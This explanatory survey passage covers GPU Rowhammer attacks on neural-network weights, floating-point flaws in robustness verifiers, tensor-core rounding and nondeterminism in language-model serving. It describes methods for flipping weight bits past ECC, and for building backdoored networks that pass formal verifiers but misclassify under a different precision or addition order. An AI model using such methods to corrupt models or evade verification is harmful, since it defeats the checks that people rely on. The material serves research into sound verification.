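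Researchers have known about Rowhammer on ordinary computers for more than a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show it on a discrete graphics processor, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. To flip a bit, they needed to read a row at least 12,300 times between refreshes. The memory has a defence that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it seems to track only 16 rows per bank (a block of rows). The attack therefore reads 17 or more, most of them decoys. The researchers found eight cells that would flip in the four banks they hammered.

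An attacker who can flip only eight memory cells out of billions can still ruin a neural network if one of those cells holds the right bit. The networks in the attack stored each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for the exponent, and ten for the fraction. If a weight is 0.0625, changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 65,536, to 4,096, while changing the lowest fraction bit makes it about 0.06256.

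The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and error correction was off. The attacker hammered its own memory to find weak cells, then released the block that contained one. A popular memory manager immediately reassigned that block to the victim, so the victim's weights landed on the weak cell. For each of five image-recognition networks, the researchers tried 50 placements and reported the most harmful one.

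| Bit that flipped | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 71.26% | 0.08% |
| Lowest fraction bit | 71.26% | 71.24% |

Flipping a bit in the exponent removed more than 99% of the accuracy within eight attempts on average. The attack failed on two other NVIDIA processors, an A100 and an RTX 3080. Lin and colleagues could not tell whether the memory in those processors resists Rowhammer or just needs a different pattern of reads.

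### Error-correcting memory and its limits

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits with each word of data. The usual scheme corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two, but it may miss three or "correct" them to a wrong value. The GPUHammer paper and NVIDIA both recommended turning ECC on, which slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

This advice held up for about a year. Three attacks, called GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, then showed that an ordinary user could take over the whole computer by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, but ECC still stopped them. Later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to read the important rows much more often than the decoys. The memory's defence acts only about once every 72 refresh commands, and they timed their reads to avoid it. The table gives the number of flipped bits per gigabyte that each paper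 reported for the same GPU model with ECC off.

| Attack on the RTX A6000 | Flipped bits per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

The paper's headline figure of 23,500 times more flips compares GPUHammer on an A6000 with GPUThor on the more vulnerable A5000. On the same GPU model, the increase is still about 7,000 times.

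ECC fails here because the number of words with two flips grows roughly with the square of the number of flips. GPUHammer found two flips in each bank, so the chance that both were in the same 16-byte word was negligible. On the A5000, GPUThor caused 23,597 flips in each bank of about 64 megabytes. If these fell at random, about 270 words across the four banks tested would contain two flips. GPUThor found 306 such words, and two words with three flips.

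Attacks on an A6000 with ECC on caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, so an attacker can keep the machine out of service. The attacks also gained control of the computer in two ways. One used three flips in the same word, which ECC corrected wrongly. The other used two flips, which ECC detects, but the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, and in that time the attacker's program can use the corrupted value.

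Even without an attacker, ECC can't catch arithmetic errors, because it only protects data in storage. When a defective core computes 0 instead of 156, the memory stores the 0 and ECC detects no error.

### Faults by chance and faults by choice

Redundancy works well against random faults. Suppose a machine departs from its model in one run in ten million. If two machines do the same calculation and compare answers, a wrong answer can get through only if both depart in the same run. If the faults are independent, that happens in at most one run in 10¹⁴. The bound on unacceptable executions becomes ten million times smaller, and the proof of the program stays the same.

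Redundancy catches an error only if the copies don't all make the same one. Two Pentiums with the same faulty table return the same wrong quotient, and Google's faulty core correctly decrypted data that it had itself encrypted wrongly with AES. Redundancy therefore needs processors of different designs to catch design errors, and at least different chips to catch manufacturing defects.

Accidental fault rates don't apply to an attacker, who can trigger the same faults on purpose. The top exponent bit of an important weight is very unlikely to flip by chance, and a non-malicious program is unlikely to use GhostWrite's faulty instruction, but researchers exploited both in attacks. People with physical access to a machine can also cause faults by tampering with it.

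If a verifier loosened the model so that any bit near an attacker's rows could change at any time, hardly any program would be provably safe, because the attacker could change its instructions as well as its data. Separating the memory is more promising. NVIDIA's processors can divide their memory so that different customers never share a bank, which prevents the tampering between customers that GPUHammer demonstrated. However, a customer's own unprivileged programs may still share a bank with the page tables.

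The memory could also count how often each row has been read and refresh the neighbours before there are enough reads to flip a bit. The standard for DDR5, a current type of main memory, includes such a scheme. A proof could then assume that no row is read more than N times between refreshes of its neighbours. But N has to be below the number of reads that flips a bit, which only measurements of real chips can show. That number was about 139,000 in DDR3 memory and about 10,000 in DDR4.

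## Neural networks proved robust, then run in floating point

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact real numbers, but computers round, so a network departs from the model in its proof on almost every run, even when every weight is intact and the chip works as designed. Faulty chips and Rowhammer attacks cause departures only occasionally. The rounding errors are usually tiny, but researchers have built networks that pass verification and then misclassify nearly every image.

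### What a robustness proof claims

An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Changes too small for people to notice can alter its choice. Robustness verification tries to rule this out near a particular image. A classifier is locally robust at an image x if it gives every image within a distance ε of x the same label as x, whether or not that label is correct. Distance often means the largest change in any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, every pixel may change at once, each by up to 0.1.

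Verifiers usually work with the margin, the score of x's label minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust at x if the margin stays positive for every image within ε of x.

Nobody can try all those images, so verifiers calculate ranges. The simplest method is interval bound propagation. Take a network with two pixels and two hidden neurons, each of which replaces a negative result with 0:

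- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- margin = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

At the image (0.6, 0.2), h₁ is 0.8, h₂ is 0.4 and the margin is 0.7. With ε = 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. h₁ lies between 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0.
3. h₂ lies between 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.
4. The margin lies between 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3 and 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.1.

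The margin can't fall below 0.3, so the network is robust at this image. The margin's true range is narrower, from 0.5 to 0.9, because x₂ cancels when the network adds h₁ and h₂. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons using the same x₂. If the last line subtracted 0.9 instead of 0.5, the calculated range would start at −0.1 and the method could not establish whether the network is robust, although the true margin would never fall below 0.1.

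A verifier is sound if it never certifies a network that isn't robust, and complete if it certifies every network that is. Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete. Complete verifiers such as MIPVerify use an optimisation solver to find the smallest possible margin, which takes much longer.

The verifier's arithmetic also rounds. Careful tools round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which keeps the exact value inside the interval. This accounts for rounding in the verifier but not in the network.

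### Sums that depend on their order

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Double precision has 53 significant binary digits, enough for every whole number up to 2⁵³, which is about nine quadrillion. Just above that, only even numbers fit. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two numbers the format can hold, and the usual rounding rule returns 2⁵³. So, working from left to right:

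- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0
- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. Double precision gives 1, but single precision, which has 24 significant binary digits, gives 0.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result can depend on how the machine groups the terms. A neuron may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the software library, the hardware and how many inputs the machine processes together. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

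### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two functions that people tend to treat as one. The theoretical network f(x; θ) takes an input x and weights θ and computes in exact real numbers. The deployed network r(x; θ, E) is the same network as it runs in an environment E, which includes the number format, the hardware, the library and the order of operations. If the order varies at random, r is the set of all outputs that can occur. This gives two kinds of soundness:

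- A verifier is theoretically sound if, whenever it certifies an image x, f gives x's label to every image within ε.
- It is practically sound if, whenever it certifies x, every possible output of r gives that label to every image within ε that the machine can represent.

Here f serves as the hardware model, and r is what the real machine computes. Their outputs usually differ slightly, so the faithfulness premise is false on almost every run. The earlier bound, which limited bad executions by the probability that the machine departs from its model, is useless when that probability is close to one. A proof about r has to limit how far its output can differ from f's.

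A verifier's intervals might still be wide enough to cover r by luck. Szász and colleagues examined this for the simplest possible computation, a sum of constants. Every network contains sums, so it inherits whatever goes wrong with them. They proved three main results:

1. An interval calculated in any order contains the exact sum. If the verifier happens to use the order that gives the smallest floating-point result, its lower bound covers every result the machine can produce, and the same holds for the largest result and the upper bound. It follows that if the machine always adds in one known order, a verifier that uses the same order and number format is practically sound.
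2. If the machine may add in any order, there are inputs and an order for the verifier such that its interval misses a result the machine can produce.
3. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the smallest result, so sorting them is not a general fix.

The sum of 1, 1 and 2⁵³ proves the second result under the usual rounding rule. A verifier that adds the ones first gets 2 and then 2⁵³ + 2, both of which the format can hold exactly. Rounding outward therefore adds nothing, and the interval is the single point 2⁵³ + 2. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ rounds back to 2⁵³ after adding each 1, so it returns 2⁵³, which is outside the interval.

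The sum of 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25 illustrates the third result. Adding from the largest down gives 2⁵³ + 6 because every addition rounds up, while adding from the smallest up gives 2⁵³ + 4.

More refined verifiers are also vulnerable. DeepPoly and the CROWN family track formulas instead of plain intervals, but for a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic. DeepZ widens its intervals to allow for rounding, so the counterexample needs nine ones instead of two. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order of addition that gives the smallest result is NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient method for every case is unlikely to exist.

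### Backdoors that the environment triggers

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues took a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons. Its makers had trained it to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The researchers added a backdoor to it. One added neuron sums constants, like the sums above, so its output depends on the precision or order of addition and not on the image. When that output has the trigger value, other added neurons shift the class scores by one position, so each digit gets another digit's score. The network classifies 98.11% of test digits correctly with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active.

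Two of the networks respond to precision and three to the order of addition. The researchers ran the latter three, Order1, Order2 and Order3, in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one image or ten. Order1 failed in five environments and Order2 in one. With the PyTorch library on a GPU, Order1 misread almost every image in batches of one but worked normally on batches of ten. A user could easily change the batch size without suspecting that it might affect whether a proof holds.

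Order3 never failed in these environments. Its added neuron sums 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it again. The result is 512 in the expected order but 0 if 2⁵³ is added first, and few orders give 0.

The researchers then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the networks with 100 test images. In the table, "caught" means the verifier certified none of the images.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
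|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |

Verifiers that missed a backdoor certified between 94 and 97 of the 100 images, about as many as for the original network. MIPVerify and MN-BaB caught Order1 by accident, because their own calculations triggered the backdoor.

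Some misses are more worrying than others. Those on Order2 are the clearest, because the network failed in an environment that people use. In the precision test, most verifiers calculated in 64 bits and the backdoor responded to 32 bits. PyTorch uses 32 bits by default, so many users would run the network that way, though a tool's developers could object that they never promised anything about 32-bit execution. Order3 is more hypothetical because nobody has observed a failure with it. Szász and colleagues count it anyway, arguing that nobody can list every order a complex environment might use. That is the right standard for a proof, but it doesn't show that the danger is common.

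The backdoors also need enormous weights, which anyone inspecting the network would notice. The researchers admit this and say their aim was theoretical, though they suggest ways to make the backdoors less obvious.

### Two earlier attacks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to change the network at all. They worked with MIPVerify and several of PyTorch's methods for computing a convolution, and looked for images in three steps:

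1. Darken a photograph until the verifier only just certifies it and would refuse if it were about a ten-millionth darker.
2. Find the image within ε that has the smallest margin. The verifier considers this margin positive, but only barely.
3. Change patches of that image at random by up to two ten-millionths, until rounding in the running network pushes the margin below zero.

The result is an image that cannot exist according to the verifier. Suitable starting points always exist if the network is continuous, classifies some image robustly, and doesn't give every image the same label. Moving from a robustly classified image to one in another class changes the smallest margin continuously from positive to negative, so somewhere along the way it is positive and as close to zero as the attacker likes. Each method of computing a convolution rounds differently, so the researchers had to search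 for adversarial images separately for each one. They also showed that an attacker who can choose the network's weights can mislead the verifier CROWN.

Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks with a backdoor that particular inputs trigger. They hid it from the verifier by exploiting numerical errors in its optimisation solver. When Szász and colleagues repeated this attack, it fooled MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, but not the tools that rely only on careful bound propagation.

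A verifier with exact arithmetic would therefore defeat Zombori and colleagues' attack. The environment-triggered backdoors would still work, because the verifier's proof would be valid for f while the user ran r. Szász and colleagues say that Jia and Rinard's attack works only when the verifier and the network use different precisions, whereas their own also works when the precisions match and only the order of operations differs.

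### Proving the code instead

One solution is to verify the program that runs, including its rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated networks into C and ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them, including ESBMC, the tool that found the silent tank alarm.

Rounding can break even simple properties. The SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, while SoftSign of about 15.000003 is 0.93749994. A verifier that assumes real numbers would prove that SoftSign never decreases, but a 32-bit program would violate that theorem.

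The benchmark has 912 programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers worked out nearly all the correct answers in advance. For functions of one 32-bit number, they tried every possible input. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the average verifier answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest.

CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but it also reported 121 bugs that did not exist. ESBMC got 162 right and none wrong. PeSCo declared ten unsafe programs safe, a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm. The average verifier solved 42% of the single-layer problems but under 10% in every category of whole networks, and no tool solved any of the 35 problems about networks that estimate probability densities. By contrast, verifiers that assume real arithmetic can handle some networks with more than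 a million neurons.

ESBMC's progress has been uneven. Its developers eliminated all 295 of its wrong answers after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved only 114, with no wrong answers.

The study also gives a rough idea of how often rounding matters when nobody is trying to exploit it. Some of the problems came from a competition for real-arithmetic verifiers, which had found counterexamples to 208 properties. When Manino and colleagues ran these counterexamples on the 32-bit C code, 206 of the properties still failed. So for these networks, faults found using real arithmetic were usually present in the C code too. This doesn't establish that real arithmetic is equally reliable for proving that faults are absent.

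A proof of this kind covers the C program as written. A GPU library running the same network adds the numbers in a different order, so the proof would not apply there.

### Making room for rounding in the margin

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, takes an approach that scales better. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. If the margin at x is 2.0, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5 and stays positive. (Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean kind, not the largest change in one pixel.)

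The method only loosely estimates how much the margin can fall, so the slack might have absorbed rounding errors without further work. Murray tested this on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which is itself formally verified and calculates with exact fractions. False certificates existed for its three image networks, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the distances people normally test, a search found no counterexample to any certificate.

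Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic, cancelling such large numbers leaves large rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The verified certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at the usual distance, but for 24 of those, Murray found an image within that distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for a network that recognises clothing and 370 for one that recognises small colour photographs. These are minimum counts, since the search can miss cases.

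The repair subtracts an allowance for rounding. Let m be the margin that the machine computes at x. The certifier accepts x if, for every competing class,

m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ bounds how far rounding can move the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it for every image within ε of x. The argument goes from the computed margin at x to the exact margin there, then to the exact margin at a nearby image, and finally to the computed margin at that image. If m is 2.0 and Lε is 1.5, E₁ + E₂ must be less than 0.5.

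The certifier calculates the allowances from a standard bound on the rounding error in a sum of n products. Apart from a correction for extremely small numbers, the error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one operation (2⁻²⁴ in single precision). For each layer, the certifier calculates how much the layer can magnify incoming error and how much new error it adds. It also checks that no number can grow too large for the format.

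This error limit holds for every order of addition, which resolves part of the difficulty Szász and colleagues raised. Finding the order with the smallest result may be infeasible, but a verifier needs only a lower bound on that result. For Order3's sum in double precision, the limit is slightly more than 512, so the range it allows includes the troublesome result of 0. The machine-checked version of the theory covers one fixed order, and the claim about every order depends on the textbook result.

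Loosening the model in this way means that some inputs can no longer be certified. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in double precision and used the measured differences to tighten the allowances.

| Network's task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
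| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The network for colour photographs lost the most because its inputs have far more pixel values, which makes them large compared with ε. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, so they take up more of the margin. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class network has the same architecture and lost barely one percentage point.

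Each check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a calculation of up to a few minutes for each network. The new certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found. It certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual distance, which is safe but doesn't help someone who wants to use one. ERAN, the only other public tool Murray knew of for networks this size, certified almost nothing in 32-bit arithmetic on four of the five image networks.

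The theorems are machine-checked, but the trusted computing base still includes the certifier, an unverified Python program. Murray ran the networks with a custom routine that rounds every operation separately, because TensorFlow, a common library, replaces some very small numbers with zero in 32-bit arithmetic. An extension of the theory covers that behaviour, but its proof is not machine-checked.

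Murray developed the proofs with the AI systems Claude Code and ChatGPT, then audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. Advocates of AI-written proofs have this division of labour in mind.

### Fixing the order, or the numbers

Szász and colleagues' first result suggests simplifying the deployed network instead of making the verifier more tolerant. If the machine always adds in one known order, interval bound propagation in that order is practically sound. They did not build such a verifier, and they point out that it would have to account for every detail of the environment, so a new library version or a different batch size could invalidate the proof.

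Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem. It stores each number as a whole number of small units, such as 256ths. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order as long as every partial sum fits, and the remaining rounding errors have a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention this as a promising route to practical soundness but do not test it. Jia and Rinard likewise recommend quantised networks, which use a small set of allowed values. However, the numbers are coarser, and there is again a risk of overflow, the fault that left the valve open in the controller with 16-bit integers.

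### Larger networks and lower precision

In experiments, Murray found false certificates at ordinary distances only for networks altered on purpose. Such alterations matter most when a network's supplier wants it to pass inspection. Jia and Rinard's attack works on unaltered networks, but the attacker must tune an image until the verifier barely certifies it. Murray's search suggests that rounding is a minor concern on ordinary test images for a network its user trained honestly in 32 bits, at least for the tasks tested.

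All these networks are small. Murray's particle-physics network has about four million weights, while even the smallest language model in Altenbernd and colleagues' corruption experiments had 60 million. FMIPVerify, another verifier that accounts for rounding, has been limited to images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The property is also modest, covering only the label of one image and its close neighbours. The equivalent for a language model is unclear, because changing a single word can rightly change the answer.

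Precision may be a bigger obstacle than size. Accelerators for large models often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and Murray's method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. For the colour photographs, each neuron in the first layer adds 3,072 products. With u at 2⁻¹¹, the error limit is about three and a half times the sum of the products' absolute values, which is too large to be useful. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which should greatly reduce the error. Murray proposes modelling this, but a proof would need an accurate description of how the accelerator adds.

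## AI accelerators and their missing formal models

Murray's allowance for rounding assumes that a processor rounds after every operation, but the matrix units that do most of the arithmetic in a large model add several products at once. They drop digits according to rules that neither NVIDIA nor AMD publishes. Researchers have recovered many of these rules by feeding the chips carefully chosen numbers and examining the answers.

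### What a proof would have to model

Proving that a language model on a rack of NVIDIA graphics processors gives a particular output for a particular prompt, down to the last bit, would require a hardware model that describes seven things accurately.

| Part of the system | What NVIDIA publishes | What it doesn't publish |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | The matrix sizes and number formats they accept | The order of addition, internal precision and rounding |
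| Native instruction set | PTX, a documented language one step above machine code | What the machine code itself, called SASS, does exactly |
| Memory ordering | Written rules for PTX programs | How the machine code and the chip enforce those rules |
| Driver | Its interfaces and part of its source code | The translator inside it that turns PTX into machine code |
| Compiler | Documentation for its CUDA language | The source code of its assembler |
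| Numerical libraries | What each function computes, and a query that names the algorithm it would choose | The order in which the algorithm adds |
| Links between chips | The source code of NCCL, which combines results from several chips | The full design of the links |

AMD publishes manuals for its native instructions, but it doesn't document its matrix arithmetic either.

Any of these parts can change the output while the weights stay the same. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the assembler may regroup a sum if it treats the change as safe. The driver translates PTX programs when they are loaded, so a driver update can also change the output.

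### How a tensor core adds

A tensor core, NVIDIA's name for its matrix unit, multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third. Each number it produces is a sum of products plus a running total from earlier steps. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, worked out how the chips do this and built a simulator that reproduces it. For most NVIDIA instructions, the procedure has four steps:

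1. Multiply each pair of inputs exactly.
2. Line up the products and the running total with whichever has the largest exponent, and cut off every binary digit beyond a fixed number of places, F.
3. Add what remains. This step loses nothing, so the order makes no difference.
4. Convert the sum to the output format. For 32-bit outputs, this cuts off digits again.

A decimal example shows how raising an input can lower the sum. Suppose a unit keeps three digits, counted from the leading digit of the largest number. It adds 9.99 and three copies of 0.09, gets 10.26 and returns 10.2. If the 9.99 rises to 10.0, the unit keeps only one decimal place, so each 0.09 becomes 0 and the answer is 10.0.

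*Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, an early study of three generations, found that a sum can decrease when one of its inputs increases, in units that add several numbers without normalizing the result after each step. This never happens in ordinary floating-point addition, and interval methods rely on that when they calculate only with the two ends of a range. Szász and colleagues' result about verifiers that add in the machine's own order therefore doesn't automatically carry over to a tensor core.

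### Reading the rules from the answers

To measure F, Xie and colleagues gave the chip −1, 1 and a small number ε, with zeros everywhere else. The exact sum is ε. They kept halving ε until the chip returned a result other than ε, which showed how many places it keeps.

The rounding tests used sums that fall between two neighbouring numbers in the format. If u is the gap between those numbers, a chip that turns 1 + 0.75u into 1 and −1 − 0.75u into −1 is rounding towards zero. A chip that returns 1 and −1 − u is rounding down.

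Finding the order of addition needs a different trick, which Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) turned into a tool called FPRev in *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations*. FPRev fills the inputs with ones, then replaces two of them with M and −M, where M is so large that adding a few ones doesn't change it. Any ones added to M or −M before the two cancel are lost to rounding, so the result is the number of ones that remain.

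The order in which a machine adds M, 1, −M and 1 can change the result if M is so large that adding 1 to M or −M has no effect after rounding. Adding from left to right loses the first 1, cancels M and −M, then adds the last 1 and returns 1. Adding in pairs, as (M + 1) + (−M + 1), loses both ones and returns 0. FPRev moves M and −M to different positions until it has enough results to reconstruct the whole order.

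FPRev also works on software libraries. NumPy's summation functions added numbers in the same order on every CPU tested, and PyTorch's did so on every GPU tested. The order varied between devices for matrix operations that relied on other libraries, including NVIDIA's cuBLAS.

### Chips that disagree

The table gives the number of binary places, F, that Xie and colleagues found on each generation of NVIDIA chips.

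| Generation | GPU tested | Places kept, 16-bit inputs | Places kept, 8-bit inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | 23 | Not supported |
| Turing | T4 | 24 | Not supported |
| Ampere | A100 | 24 | Not supported |
| Ada Lovelace | RTX 4090 | 24 | 13 |
| Hopper | H100 | 25 | 13 |
| Blackwell | B200 and RTX PRO 6000 | 25 | 25 |

If a program adds 4,096 products, each equal to 2⁻¹⁴ (about 0.00006), to a running total of 1, the exact answer is 1.25. A Hopper tensor core with 8-bit inputs keeps only thirteen binary places, so it cuts off each product and leaves the total at 1. Developers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that this low precision significantly reduced the accuracy of a model they trained. They worked around it by keeping the running total in the chip's ordinary arithmetic units.

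AMD's chips differ even more from one another. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), the CDNA 1 generation rounds the exact sum once, CDNA 2 adds in pairs, and CDNA 3 aligns numbers much as NVIDIA's chips do. But with 16-bit inputs, CDNA 3 rounds the running total down instead of towards zero. Xie and colleagues used it to compute 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001 and got −0.25. The products are 2²² and the chip keeps 24 binary places below that, so the smallest step is 0.25, and −0.000001 rounds down to −0.25. A chip that rounds towards zero or to the nearest number would return 0. CDNA 3's 8-bit instructions include a check that prevents this error.

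Xie and colleagues ran every matrix instruction on nine GPUs, seven from NVIDIA and two from AMD, with more than a million random sets of inputs for each. The simulator matched the hardware bit for bit, except for some unused bits in "not a number" results. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) presents separate models, also refined against large randomised tests. These tests matter because plausible guesses have been wrong. *Modeling Deep Learning Accelerator Enabled GPUs* (2018) treated the sum inside a tensor core as a binary tree of additions, which later experiments disproved.

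A million random tests are good evidence about typical inputs but can easily miss errors on rare ones. By Intel's estimate, the Pentium's division error affected about one random division in ten billion, so a million random tests would almost certainly have missed it. Specially chosen inputs help, but only with behaviour somebody thought to look for.

A simulator computes the result for one input at a time, so a logical description is more useful for a proof. Researchers have written one for three generations of tensor cores in the language of an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. They used it to compare two published methods for getting nearly single-precision accuracy from half-precision tensor cores. The newer method was designed to be more accurate but is less accurate for certain inputs.

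### A library that skips the end of a sum

Programs rarely use tensor cores directly. They usually call a library such as cuBLAS to multiply two matrices, and the library divides the work according to the matrices' size.

Yang and colleagues reconstructed those choices with a method like FPRev's. In one test, where each output was a sum of 576 products, they set all the products to zero except a tiny number at the start and a large number next to its negative. They then moved the large pair along the sum. While the pair was in the same part of the sum as the tiny number, the answer was 0. Once the pair reached position 192, the answer was the tiny number, so the library must split the sum there.

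They then wrote their own multiplication routines in Triton, an open-source language for GPU programs, and compared them with cuBLAS on 110,813 matrix shapes on a Blackwell chip. The results were identical for all but 60 shapes, for which cuBLAS was wrong.

For example, when cuBLAS multiplied two matrices filled with ones, each output should have been the sum of 8,648 products, which is 8,648, but the library returned 8,640. It adds products in steps of 64, so 8,648 products make 135 full steps with 8 products left over. It gave nine groups of threads 15 full steps each and didn't assign the last 8 products to any group. PyTorch's ordinary multiplication never reaches the faulty routine, but a program that calls cuBLAS directly can. A proof that assumes the library adds every product would have a false premise for matrices of these shapes. Allowing for rounding error wouldn't fix the proof,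 because the missing products can be any size.

Yang and colleagues also built a checker that determines whether two compiled programs always give the same bits. In tests on 51,152 compiled versions of GPU programs, it never wrongly reported two as equivalent. They say its guarantee stops at PTX because NVIDIA doesn't document the machine code below it. The checker also assumes that a tensor core adds exactly and rounds once, whereas Xie and colleagues found that it drops digits before adding. This difference probably does little harm, since the checker mainly needs the order of addition within one instruction not to matter, and that is true in both accounts.

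### Two threads and a flag

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and they often pass results to one another through memory. Suppose `data` and `flag` both start at 0:

| Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|
| Writes 42 to `data` | Reads `flag` and gets 1 |
| Writes 1 to `flag` | Reads `data` |

On a GPU, thread 2 may read 0 instead of 42, because the new value of `flag` can reach it before the new value of `data`. A hardware model in which writes always arrive in order would allow only 42.

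In 2015 researchers ran thousands of short memory-ordering tests on real GPUs under heavy load. They observed many orderings that programmers didn't expect, and found that some widely held assumptions, including ones in official tutorials, were false.

NVIDIA has since published a memory model for PTX. According to *AccelSync* (2026), a paper on checking synchronisation in accelerator programs, Lustig and colleagues wrote the model in a formal language and supported it with machine-checked proofs. The model links each read to the write that supplied its value and defines which combinations of links can occur. With plain reads and writes, thread 2 can see 0. To prevent this, thread 1 must mark its write to `flag` as a "release" and thread 2 must mark its read of `flag` as an "acquire". The marks also have a scope, such as one group of threads or the whole GPU, and the guarantee holds only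 if the scope includes both threads.

The chip doesn't run PTX, however. It runs machine code translated from PTX, so the model holds only if the translation preserves the model's rules and the chip obeys them. Outsiders can test for violations, but they can't prove either condition without a description of the machine code or the circuit.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Companies that serve language models process requests from many users in batches. Yang and colleagues explain that the batch size changes how a GPU splits up its sums, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

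A language model writes by repeatedly scoring possible next words or word fragments and choosing one. If two candidates have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and that may change everything after it. This can happen even if the model always picks the highest score and every calculation is repeatable, because the user can't control which other requests are in the batch. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a model with 7 billion weights, in which changing the batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation altered accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

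Programs that run on a GPU are called kernels, but they are unrelated to operating-system kernels. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of its position in the batch or what else the batch contains. The obvious way to do this is to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, but that prevents the software from choosing the fastest method for each size.

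Newer systems try to avoid that slowdown. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape constant so that the ordinary kernels always make the same choices. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets the software choose among fast kernels but fixes the few values that would make its choice depend on the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) includes a test of what happens when one request out of 11 needs a reproducible answer and the whole batch has to use batch-invariant kernels.

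| Reported by | Method | Cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM-42* | Batch-invariant kernels for the whole batch | 56% lower throughput |
| *BlockLock* | Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM, a serving program | More than twice the delay |
| *BlockLock* | Batch of fixed shape | 5.4% to 6.9% more delay |
| Xin and colleagues | Deterministic modes of two serving programs | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per word fragment |
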